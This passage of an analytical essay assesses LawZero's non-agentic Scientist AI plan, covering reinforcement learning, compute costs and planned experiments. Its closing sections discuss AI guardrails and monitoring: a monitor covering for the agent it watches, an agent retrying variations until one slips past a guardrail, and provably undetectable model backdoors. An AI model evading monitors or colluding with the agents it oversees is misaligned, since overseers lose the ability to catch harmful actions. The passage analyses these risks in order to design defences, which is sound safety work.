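GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. It also beat GPT-4.5, which was the better predictor. Some of the gain comes from the extra computation that o1 and o3 use for each answer, although reinforcement learning taught them to use it well.

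The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their capability still rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) likewise attributes a likely speed-up in general AI progress to long reasoning trained with reinforcement learning.

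Reinforcement learning can also make a small model competitive on a particular skill. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce figures from research papers without seeing the originals. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 310 tasks from 100 papers.

Prediction training is still improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That is encouraging for a design that depends on prediction, but it also raises the standard a Scientist AI has to meet.

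### Learning to act without rewards

LawZero excludes reinforcement learning from the Predictor's training because it could give the system goals of its own. The requirement is called consequence invariance, which LawZero defines as a property of training that prevents feedback about downstream outcomes. The Predictor can learn from how well it explains past data, but not from what its answers cause people to do.

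Bengio proposed several substitutes in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Proofs and program outputs, which the design already treats as facts, could serve as one, since developers use the same data to teach current models to reason. The Predictor could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. The system would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely and which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most, then choose accordingly.

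Practice produces better training data as an agent improves, while a fixed set of other agents' records stays the same. If a task takes 20 steps and the recorded agents choose correctly 80% of the time at each step, they complete about 1% of their attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate at each step to 90%, the agent completes about 12%, so its next round of training has many more successes to learn from. The success rate in the fixed records is still 1%. The Predictor could partly make up for this by combining good steps from different failed attempts, and Bengio expects LawZero to retrain or fine-tune it as new observations arrive. Nobody has shown that these methods would teach skills as efficiently as practice does.

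Choosing the action with the highest predicted success also magnifies the Predictor's errors. If 100 actions each have a 50% chance of success and the Predictor's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 63%. The same selection can favour actions whose risk the Predictor has underestimated. Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and judge harm, and training it not to optimize heavily where its judgments of harm are uncertain. He described this agentic version as more recent work that he had not yet said much about.

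Wiblin raised the practical concern that a year or two earlier, language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and developers needed a lot of extra training to fix that. Bengio replied that models could learn such skills from the right records of actions and consequences. This is plausible but one of the least tested parts of the plan.

### Frontier compute and LawZero's budget

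机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply in that thread points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

By a rough estimate, LawZero's commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars could pay for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, but the run would use up much of the money. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 69 million hours, which would cost about 140 million US dollars at an assumed price of 2 US dollars an hour. With the illustrative training multiplier of 9.3 calculated earlier, the run would cost about 1.3 billion US dollars.

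The final training run is also only part of the expense. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An outsider with Anthropic's computing power but not its methods would probably get a weaker model.

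Better data may matter more than the improvements in architecture that Bengio expects to carry over. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. LawZero can use the public datasets but not the frontier companies' private ones. It would also have to check that data chosen for next-word prediction suits its own objective.

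LawZero's new funding will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). In February, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff.

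### The planned experiments

LawZero plans two kinds of test. In one, it would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. By the same rough calculation, training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would cost under 1 million US dollars, or about 8 million with the multiplier of 9.3. LawZero can clearly afford this test even if its method is inefficient.

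In the other test, LawZero would fine-tune a larger existing model, preferably one that has not yet had reinforcement learning. The formal guarantees would no longer apply, but the result would be closer to a usable product. Bengio hopes deception will fall steadily as fine-tuning continues, without the model losing ability.

That loss may be hard to measure. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the open-weight models LawZero had tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. LawZero could control for this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model for equally long with the ordinary objective and comparing the two on new questions.

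Neither test has produced published results. LawZero's research page includes design papers and a study of whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect changes to their own internal activations. It does not include a trained Predictor.

### Three standards for keeping pace

The most demanding standard is to match frontier agents at tasks such as writing software or running experiments. According to Bengio, an agentic Scientist AI would need frontier-scale compute, which LawZero can't afford. It would also need a substitute for reinforcement learning that works at that scale. Frontier models are also improving quickly. On Anthropic's index, the score of the company's best model rose from 169.9 in June 2026, for Fable 5, to 186.3 in November, for an unreleased model.

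A Scientist AI could instead aim to match frontier models' predictive accuracy. This is closer to what its training optimizes, and Bengio and colleagues' argument about next-token prediction applies here. The main obstacle is efficiency. If the two gains Patel and Han measured multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years. At that rate, a Scientist AI that needed 9.3 times as much computation would be about three and a half years behind an ordinary model trained on the same budget. The delay would be shorter if progress at the frontier is faster than in those small public models. A fair test would give both systems the same total computation and score them on events after their training data ended.

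The least demanding standard for an explicit probabilistic model is to be good enough to judge a frontier agent's actions. A guardrail only has to estimate whether a plan will cause harm, which may take less compute than inventing the plan. Wiblin noted that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He suggested that a less intelligent monitor built differently might be less likely to cover for the agent, and Bengio agreed.

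But an agent may find loopholes in a less capable guardrail. Suppose the guardrail misses 1% of dangerous actions, and an agent can keep proposing variations, each with an independent chance of passing. After 1,000 attempts, at least one will almost certainly have passed. If the company shuts the agent down after three blocked attempts, the chance that any attempt passes is only about 3%. A less capable guardrail can therefore be useful if the company treats repeated blocked attempts as a warning.

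Some actions are also much harder to judge than to carry out. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a machine-learning model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. A guardrail might therefore be able to stop an agent from deleting a hospital's records long before it could approve a new AI model the agent had trained.
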